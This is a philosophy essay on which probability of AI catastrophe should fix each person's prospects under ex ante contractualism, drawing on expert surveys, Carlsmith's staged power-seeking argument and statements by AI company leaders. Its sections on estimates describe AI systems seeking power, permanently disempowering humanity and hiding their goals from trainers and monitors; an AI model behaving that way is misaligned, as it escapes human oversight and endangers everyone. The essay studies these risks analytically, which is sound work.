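# Which probabilities fix a person's prospects when estimates of AI catastrophe diverge

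## How a test of justification to each person uses probabilities

Contractualism is the moral theory that an act is right only if the person who does it can justify it to everyone it affects. Its best-known form is in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). One version, ex ante contractualism, holds that a risky act is permissible only if it is justifiable to each person given what she stood to gain or lose beforehand, rather than how things turned out. Its verdicts therefore depend on probabilities, which are undisputed for some risks but not for advanced AI. Published estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control out of human hands run from almost zero to almost one, so whether a decision to build it passes the test can depend on which estimate is used.

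### Complaints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives Scanlon's formula, on which an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A person can object to a principle because of what it would do to her, but not because of the sum of its effects on many people or the good of the world at large. Her reason to object is called her complaint, and it is stronger the more she would lose under the principle compared with an alternative. She cannot reasonably reject the principle if every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else.

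In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists compare complaints only one at a time, and Ann's complaint against being left to die is stronger than any one person's complaint about a headache, so they would save Ann. A utilitarian, who adds up welfare across people, would let her die to prevent enough headaches.

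In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) half regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. He stands by the idea of justifiability to others, but thinks his original formulation has serious problems. He also allows that facts about reasons may not be fully determinate, in which case some questions of right and wrong may have no definite answer.

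### Objecting before the outcome is known

Ann's case involves no uncertainty, but real cases nearly always involve some. In an example Rüger borrows from Barbara Fried, someone who points a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger will very probably kill or injure that person, but the gun may misfire or be empty. So contractualists have to say what a person can object to when she faces only a chance of harm beforehand.

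On the ex ante version, a person objects to her prospect, which is the set of possible outcomes for her under an option, each weighted by its probability beforehand. A 1-in-1,000 risk of death then gives her a complaint one-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. On the ex post version, people object to the outcomes themselves. If someone is going to die, her complaint counts at full strength, even though nobody yet knows who she is.

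James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice between ex ante and ex post objections as a dilemma. Ex post objections make it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates, while ex ante objections may turn the theory back into the cost-benefit accounting that contractualists wanted to avoid. James favors the ex ante view, as does Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*. According to Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon first defended an ex post version but has since adopted an ex ante one.

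Frick's main argument, as Rüger reports it, starts from a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one of the children would therefore pick Vaccine 2 for her. The same is true for every child, so Frick concludes that Vaccine 2 is justifiable to all of them, including the thousand or so who will die, since it was the better choice for each of them at the time. The ex post version of the test favours Vaccine 1, because with a million children at risk some child is practically certain to die from Vaccine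 2, and her complaint outweighs any complaint about a paralysed leg.

The argument depends on the chance of failure being 0.1%. If it were 25%, Vaccine 2 would be worth 7.5 to each child, and the same reasoning would favour Vaccine 1. In a thought experiment, the author stipulates the probability, so no one can dispute it.

Critics have found cases where the ex ante version seems to go wrong. Suikkanen recounts the case that first turned Scanlon against it, a rule under which the authorities force a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Beforehand, everyone might expect to benefit from such a rule, because medical progress will probably help them and their chance of being selected is tiny. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026) uses another case, a vaccine that kills anyone with a certain gene. Exactly ten inhabitants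 have the gene, and nobody knows which ten. If the population is large enough, each inhabitant's prospects are better with the vaccine, yet the ex ante view would forbid the same vaccination if people knew who the ten were.

These objections have less force against the ex ante treatment of human extinction than against its treatment of vaccines. In Frick's case, the chance that some child dies is close to 1, while each child's chance is 0.001, so the ex ante and ex post versions diverge because they start from different probabilities. In an extinction everyone dies together, so the chance that someone dies of it is the same as the chance that any given person does. Ex post contractualists also need a probability. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) argues that when harm is possible but not guaranteed, they too should discount the complaint of whoever would be worst off,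 based on how improbable the harm is.

### Prospects and the number they need

Suikkanen describes the ex ante calculation for burdens: a person multiplies each possible burden by its likelihood and adds up the products. With benefits included, the value of an option *a* to a person is

V(a) = Σ p(s) × w(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, p(s) is the probability of each state, and w(a, s) is her welfare if the agent chooses *a* and *s* is the actual state. If another option has a higher total for her, the difference is a natural measure of her complaint against *a*.

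An invented example shows how much depends on p. A company is deciding whether to build an advanced AI system. If it builds the system and things go well, a person gains the worth of 10 good years of life. If it builds and a catastrophe follows, which here means human extinction, she loses 40. If it does not build, her welfare stays as it was. Write p for the probability of extinction if the company builds. Her expected change is then

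10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

which is zero at p = 20%. That is her break-even probability: below it the company's building the system improves her prospect, and above it her prospect gets worse. At an estimate of 0.1% her expected change is +9.95 years, at 5% it is +7.5, and at 90% it is −35. Real estimates are about as far apart as these three.

Nothing in the formula settles what p is. There are at least five candidates:

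- the developer's credence, which is the company's own degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that building will end in catastrophe;
- the evidential probability, which is the degree to which a body of evidence supports that claim, whatever anyone believes;
- a pooled estimate, which is one probability that someone computes from the estimates of several people;
- the credences of the people who would bear the risk;
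- the objective chance, which is a probability that belongs to the world and not to anyone's knowledge of it.

Writers on contractualism and risk narrow this list only a little. Rüger notes that Frick means epistemic probability, which reflects limits on what people know, and not indeterminacy in physical reality. That excludes objective chance but leaves the other four, which are all epistemic in some way. Steuwer disagrees with Frick and gives objective chance priority. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, holds that ex ante contractualism fits common intuitions in many cases "regardless of our interpretation of probability claims". That may well be true of his cases, in which saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk. It does not hold in the AI example, where moving from one person's estimate to another's can turn a gain into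 a loss.

James comes closest to saying whose information counts. He holds that principles are relative to agents, because some agents have information that others lack. A driver may not have to take into account the small risk of killing someone on one trip to the shop, while a regulator who can see the same risk repeated over thousands of trips may have to act on it. If he is right, a company and a government might properly use different probabilities for the same AI system, and a person at risk would have one prospect in the company's decision and another in the government's.

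### Facts, evidence and belief

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished three senses of "wrong" that help to sort the candidate probabilities. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the agent's beliefs about those facts true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the beliefs that the available evidence gives her decisive reason to hold true.

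*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates the distinction with someone who snatches a sweet from a baby for fun, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He has in fact saved the child's life, but given what he believed, he has done something mean. Someone else might see a label warning that the sweet is poisonous to infants, fail to conclude that it would harm the baby, and leave the baby to eat it. He has done nothing wrong given his beliefs, but he has gone wrong relative to his evidence.

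The three senses also yield different values in the AI example. Suppose that the developer believes p to be 0.1%, that the evidence supports 30%, and that the system turns out well. Building it was then worth +9.95 years to the person on the developer's belief, −5 on the evidence and +10 on the facts.

Parfit's best-known example, set out in Kiesewetter (2012), *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, counts against letting the facts settle the matter. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, floodwater is rising, and the rescuer does not know which shaft they are in. If she floods one shaft, she has an even chance of saving all of them or killing all of them. If she floods both, she is certain to save 90. She should flood both, even though she knows that someone with all the facts would flood only the empty shaft.

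The rescuer's choice to flood both shafts also passes the ex ante test. Flooding one shaft gives each miner a 50% chance of survival, while flooding both gives each a 90% chance, provided that each is equally likely to be among the ten who die. She can therefore justify her choice to every miner beforehand. By a standard that used only the facts, her choice would be wrong and she should flood the empty shaft, but she doesn't know which shaft is empty. Parfit accordingly held that people deciding what to do can ignore the fact-relative sense. Steuwer makes a similar point about contractualism when he asks what it could mean for a theory of risk to be concerned with outcomes if its purpose is to guide people who don't know the outcome.

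The AI developer is in the rescuer's position. "Build only if no catastrophe will follow" is correct advice given the facts, but a developer who doesn't know whether catastrophe will follow can't use it to decide. Unless the world itself is chancy, a person with all the facts would assign every outcome a probability of 0 or 1, and there would be no risk left to justify. As James observes, an ex post contractualist can let the evidence guide the decision while holding that the facts determine whether it was right. But then the developer doesn't use the contractualist's account of rightness when deciding, and she must still specify which probability should guide the decision.

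The remaining options are belief and evidence, and Kiesewetter's criticism of Parfit bears on the choice between them. Parfit held that only facts give people reasons. On his account, the belief-relative and evidence-relative senses concern the reasons someone would have if certain beliefs were true. Kiesewetter replies that such hypothetical truths do not matter in themselves. For example, you can safely ignore what you would have reason to do if a random stranger's beliefs were true. Parfit therefore needs to explain why some of these truths matter and others do not.

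Anyone who proposes a value of p must show why it should count in a justification addressed to the person at risk. A developer's or forecaster's sincere belief in a number is not enough. Appealing to "the evidence" is not fully adequate either, because there is more than one body of evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine article distinguishes what an agent ought to do given the evidence available, given the evidence available *to her*, and given what other people know and she does not. A company with unpublished test results and a member of the public who has read the newspapers could both reason correctly and arrive at different figures.

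### Why a positive prospect is not enough

Even with p settled, a positive expected change does not by itself make building permissible. The figures above compare building only with not building, and there may be a better third option. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company could first spend some years on safety work, which would cut the person's gain from 10 good years to 9 and the probability of extinction from 5% to 1%. Building later is then worth 9 × 0.99 − 40 × 0.01 = 8.51 years to her, compared with 7.5 for building now. She therefore has a complaint of about one year against building now, even though building now would be better for her than never building.

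A person may also have complaints that no welfare figure captures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that assigns burdens by race. She can reject this rule even if assigning burdens at random would impose equally heavy ones, because assigning them by race fails to respect her status as a person.

Other people's complaints also count. A second, younger person might gain only 1 good year from the system if things go well and lose 60 in an extinction. Her expected change is 1 − 61p, so she breaks even at about p = 1.6%. At p = 5%, she expects to lose 2.05 years if the company builds, while the first person expects to miss out on 7.5 if it does not. If these are the only two people and the only two options, the first person's complaint is stronger and building passes the test, although it worsens the second person's prospect. At p = 18%, the first person still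 expects to gain 1 year from building, but the second expects to lose 9.98, so building fails. The verdict changes at neither person's break-even probability but at about 9.9%, where the two complaints are equally strong.

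## What the published estimates of AI catastrophe measure and how far apart they are

In the two-person example above, the verdict changed when the chance of extinction reached about 9.9%. The median answer in the best-known survey of AI researchers is 10%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the researchers were not estimating the chance of extinction if one company builds one system. Published estimates differ in the event they describe, the period they cover and their assumptions about how people will respond.

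### What individual experts have said

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports both ends of the range. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks the chance is effectively zero. "P(doom)" is the informal name for such an estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential afterwards. That includes permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, as well as extinction, so "doom" need not mean death.

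Some people who work or have worked on AI safety at AI companies have estimated the chance of extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes these last two figures from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts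 and admits that safety teams are overrepresented among them.

"More than 10%" is also a lower bound, which may not be enough to determine a person's prospects. The person in the first section's example gains 4.5 years from building if the probability of extinction is 11%, but loses 35 years if it is 90%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question on catastrophe is how likely respondents think it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

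AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

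The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles for a December 2024 survey with matching figures: a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. If all these answers were values of p in the first section's example, the person would gain 9.5 years at the lower quartile, 5 at the median and 0.85 at the mean, but lose 2.5 at the upper quartile. Researchers in the same field, answering the same question, would then disagree about whether building is good for her.

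Nine in ten of those invited to take the AI Impacts survey did not reply. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew its sample from. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, and opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In December 2024, only 34% told AI Impacts that a slower pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and the same share chose a faster one. But the questions and respondents differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of a change.

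Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Wording matters elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

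The average estimate for catastrophe was 18.2% across the three versions of the question and 18.3% for the main version alone. This suggests that small changes of wording have no large effect, but it does not answer Dietterich's objection, since every version raised the possibility of extinction. Portfolio notes that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more, day to day, about disinformation.

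Who answers the question may affect the estimates more than how it is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a survey that asked the audience at a public event at Harvard University a close variant of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was between 40% and 60%. The likely reasons the paper lists for the difference from the AI Impacts results include the audience's choice to attend an event about the existential risk of AI, a small change in the wording, and the two years that had passed.

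### Two pictures of what AI is

In his own survey, Field looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a short passage about AI.

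The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously. Safety researchers gave the statement about turning AIs off an average score of 1.29, and academics gave it 2.93, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

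The clusters are loose tendencies, and some respondents held views typical of more than one. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A researcher might, for example, put the risk at 2%, think that worth her colleagues' attention, and still find the public discussion much too gloomy.

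Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. He suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to low estimates, but worrying about AI could equally lead people to read about AI safety. The sample also included no more than about ten safety researchers, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. So the survey gives a person at risk no good reason to discount the estimates of either camp. It is more useful for showing that the camps disagree about whether AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, and whether people could stop them if they did.

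### Estimates built from stages

Some authors estimate the risk by splitting it into stages. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
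2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
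6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns each of six claims a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get the probability that all six are true. In April 2021 his estimate was about 5%, which he called highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask instead what could save humanity, and find four possibilities. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might be able to detect and disable the systems whose goals do not. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers of protection fail, so the probability of destruction is again a product.

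Multiplying probabilities turns small disagreements about each one into a large disagreement about the result. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical person who gives the same probability to each of Carlsmith's claims, or to the failure of each of the four layers.

| Probability at each stage | All six claims true | All four layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 13.0% |
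| 70% | 11.8% | 24.0% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 53.1% | 65.6% |

Raising the probability of each of six stages from 60% to 70% is enough to go from roughly Carlsmith's first estimate to his second. The AI Impacts quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% would correspond to about 46%, 68% and 79% at each stage. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability they give to companies having strong incentives to deploy such systems is nearer 68% or 79%.

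Strong doubt about a single step is enough to put an estimate near zero, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Someone who is almost sure that AI systems will never seek power on their own account can be undecided about everything else and still reach an estimate as low as LeCun's. A very high estimate can't come from a chain of uncertain steps, since reaching 99% through six steps would require being about 99.8% sure of each. Yampolskiy need not be that confident about Carlsmith's six claims, because they describe a single route to catastrophe with a deadline of 2070, and someone may count other routes and later dates.

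Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives a result that depends on how many steps an author divides the argument into. A cautious person who gives 70% to any plausible claim gets 34% from three steps and 12% from six, though the argument may be the same. Carlsmith lists the number of steps among his reasons for caution. Stages can also fail together. If two safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing and are independent, the chance that both fail is 25%. If the same cause would defeat both, such as a system clever enough to hide its goals from its trainers and its monitors, the chance may be close to 50%. The remedy for both problems is to estimate the probability of each step given everything that has gone wrong so far, which is harder than it sounds.

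### From a published figure to one person's chance

A person assessing her own prospects needs to know how likely she is to be harmed, and how badly. A published probability of catastrophe differs from that in several ways.

The most obvious is how many people the event would harm. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic, as opposed to existential, when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and humanity can recover. Suppose that someone publishes a 10% probability of "AI catastrophe", made up of a 4% chance of extinction and a 6% chance of an event that kills one person in ten. For someone no more exposed than anyone else, the probability of being killed is

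0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.046

or 4.6%, less than half of the published figure. If she lives where the smaller event would kill three people in ten, it is 5.8%.

This also affects her prospect in years. Suppose that building gains her 10 years if there is no catastrophe, loses her 40 if she dies in one, and makes no difference if she survives one. If the 10% is read as a chance of extinction, her expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5 years. If it includes smaller catastrophes that she might survive, and her chance of dying in a catastrophe is 4.6%, her expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.046 × 40, or 7.16 years.

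Ex ante and ex post contractualism also differ for the smaller event, though not when everyone dies together. With the smaller event, there is a 10% chance that somebody dies but only a 4.6% chance that any given person does.

Some definitions make the gap far wider. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an expert study that gives a 10% chance of an AI harm causing more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so at that threshold the average person's chance of dying is about 1 in 80,000. Hubinger's 10% is the chance of everyone dying, so the risk is at least 1 in 10 for each person alive when it happens.

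Disempowerment is harder to convert into lost years of life. The AI Impacts question combines it with extinction, so a respondent's 10% might be nearly all one or nearly all the other. People who no longer control the world could still live comfortably and lose much less than 40 years, or they could live under a permanent tyranny and be worse off than if they had died. The correction can therefore go in either direction, and nobody can work it out from the survey's median.

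The estimates also differ in time horizon. The AI Impacts question, as worded above, has no deadline. If a 10% chance of extinction is spread evenly over the next hundred years, a person with 40 years to live has a 4% chance of it happening in her lifetime, and would lose 20 years on average if it did. Her expected loss is 0.8 years, compared with the 4 years she would get by multiplying 10% by 40. Hubinger's estimate has a horizon of a decade, so accounting for timing changes her expected loss little unless she is already old.

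Finally, forecasts usually include assumptions about human conduct. A forecaster who expects governments to step in may give a low figure because she thinks nobody will build the dangerous systems. In the layered model, a ban on research is one of the things that can save humanity, but it can't count as a safeguard when the question is what happens if people go ahead. If a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10% overall, thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such systems, and sees no danger if no one does, her probability of extinction given that someone builds them is 20%. That is the break-even point for the person in the first section's example. Conversely, an estimate that assumes no further safeguards is too high for a developer who intends to add some.

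### The difference one developer makes

Even a correctly converted estimate covers AI development as a whole, but a complaint against a company has to be about what that company does. The strength of the complaint depends on how much worse the person's prospects are if the company builds AI than if it doesn't. If rivals will keep building either way, most of the risk and most of the benefit are present in both cases.

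Suppose the probability of extinction is 10% if the company builds AI and 9.5% if it stays out, and its rivals would bring the same benefits without it. The person's expected gain is 5 years if the company builds and 5.25 years if it stays out. She therefore has a complaint of a quarter of a year against building, although the company would have been credited with a gain of 5 years if we had compared AI with no AI.

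Small changes in the assumptions reverse this conclusion. If the company's participation raised the benefit of a good outcome from 10 years to 10.5, building would leave her 0.2 years better off. If the company were more careful than its rivals, so that the risk without it was 11%, staying out would leave her half a year worse off, and she would have a complaint against that choice instead.

People in the industry already argue about this difference, mostly without numbers. SMARTmania reports that Nanda would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop on their own. According to Financial Express, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worries that a company may hesitate to slow down because a rival could carry on. None of these positions follows from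 an estimate of the total risk, since two people could agree that it is 10% and still disagree about whether one company adds half a percentage point or takes one away.

Counting only marginal differences can understate the risk that companies create together. Suppose five companies together create a 10% risk, and any one of them could reduce it to 9.5% by dropping out, because the other four would take up most of its work. The five differences add up to 2.5 percentage points, but if all five stopped, the risk would fall by the full 10. If the others would completely replace any company that dropped out, then counting only marginal differences implies that nobody has a complaint against any single company about the risk they create together.

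Contractualists can avoid this problem because, in Scanlon's formula, people accept or reject principles, and a principle applies to everyone in the same position. They would then compare a principle that lets all five companies build with one that lets none of them build, and would count the whole 10% risk and the whole benefit. James's contrast between the driver and the regulator suggests the same approach. A government that could stop every company would have to consider the total, even if each company could truthfully say that its own share was small. A government that can stop only the companies on its own territory is in between, and needs to estimate how companies abroad would respond.

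## The developer's own credence

The simplest way to settle p is to let the decision-maker supply it. A company deciding whether to build an AI system would calculate each person's prospect from its own credence that building will end in catastrophe. If that credence is 5%, the person in the running example stands to gain 7.5 years, and the company may tell her so.

Welfare economists often assume something like this without comment. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who acts for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if some risk of extinction remained. A single planner has a single set of probabilities, so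 the question of whose to use doesn't arise. Real developers have rivals, investors and critics with their own estimates.

### Why start from what the developer believes

One argument for the proposal is that nobody can act on a probability she doesn't believe. If the right figure is 30% and the developer is convinced it is 1%, telling her to act on the right figure gives her no usable advice.

The other argument is that people are answerable for acting against their own estimates. If a developer thinks building carries a 30% chance of extinction, she can't defend herself by citing a survey with a median of 10% that she thinks is wrong. By the developer's own estimate, building takes 5 years from the person in the example, who can fairly object that the developer went ahead despite expecting it to be bad for them.

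Neither argument establishes the proposal. A driver can only act on what she believes the speed limit is, but the limit is still the number on the sign. The point about answerability applies to developers who build despite a high estimate, but it gives no reason to think that a low estimate makes building acceptable.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given figures several times. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that things will probably go really well, but that there is a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The question was about AI destroying humanity, but his answer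 could cover other disasters. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, so they look more like a way of speaking than a careful forecast.

Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gives a range of 10% to 25% for Amodei and 10% to 20% for Elon Musk, who runs xAI. If these were probabilities of extinction, the person in the running example would gain 5 years from building at 10%, break even at 20%, and lose 2.5 years at 25%. Amodei's range therefore leaves open whether building is good or bad for her. Sundar Pichai of Google gave no figure in 2025. Axios quotes him as optimistic about the outcome even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

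Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also avoids giving a figure. When a reporter asked him on 30 July 2026 for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, he answered "very low" and would not give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he told Fortune that a 10% chance of "killing everybody" within this decade would be unacceptable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) adds that he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate and that companies must not take the risk "whether it's 10 or eight or six". Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports his claim that OpenAI has never taken a 10% risk of this kind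 and would not.

Altman's standard is stricter than the break-even test. At 6% the person in the running example would still gain 7 years, yet he says nobody should take that risk. But he hasn't said what he thinks the risk is, and "very low" could mean one in a million or one in fifty. If the developer's credence fixes everyone's prospects and the developer keeps it private, nobody else can check whether the project is justifiable to them. His answer also covered only extinction. In a podcast described in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said AI could also go wrong if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person, company or country became far too powerful.

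### What they have said about slowing down

Altman said in late July 2026 that the industry might have to slow AI development so that society could protect itself against new capabilities, according to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed, though two days later Altman added that slowing did not mean stopping.

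Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, then by his own credence building at full speed is worse for nearly everyone than building more slowly. People therefore have a complaint against building at full speed, even if it is better for them than never building.

Two months later, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, and that they can make the risk very small "with the right choices". This is compatible with the formula for prospects, which needs a separate probability for each option. A person at risk needs to know the probability of catastrophe given what Anthropic will actually do, in a world where other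 companies and governments may choose badly, but Amodei does not give one. He says that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's own commitments are modest so far. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company has delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting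 group, disagrees with Amodei about how hard the technical problem is. Relying on the developer's credence ignores Lifland's view without resolving that disagreement.

### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You work out that this would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and you say no. Häggström thinks Sam Altman faced a similar choice in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.

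Häggström points out that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI risk, much more is at stake on both sides, and the driver asks his passengers while Altman has asked almost nobody. He thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has, but this is less clear for an ex ante contractualist.

The number of lives at stake matters less to a contractualist than to someone who adds up deaths. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on a tiny probability multiplied by a huge loss. A contractualist instead compares what each person could lose with what that same person could gain. If a passenger would lose 40 years of life in a crash, saving five minutes breaks even at a crash probability of about 1 in 4 million. In the running example, the break-even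 probability is 1 in 5. The taxi case is clear because the passengers have almost nothing to gain, so it is a better model for releasing one slightly improved product than for a decision about AI that might cure most diseases.

The missing probability is a bigger problem if the developer's credence fixes people's prospects. In the original case the passenger does the calculation, and we take her 1% to be correct. Suppose instead that the driver, who is vain about his driving, sincerely puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 10 million. If his credence fixes the prospects, the jump gains each passenger about three minutes on average, and he can justify it to all of them. If the chance is 1%, each of them loses about 146 days on average. It would be absurd to tell the passengers that the driver's confidence in himself had improved their prospects.

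The driver's question is valuable because his passengers can say no. Häggström accepts that eight billion people can't each have a veto, since that would rule out nearly every large project, and he calls for democratic consent instead. Contractualism doesn't require anyone's actual consent, so a developer doesn't fail its test just by not asking. But asking would at least let people with no stake in her being right examine her estimate.

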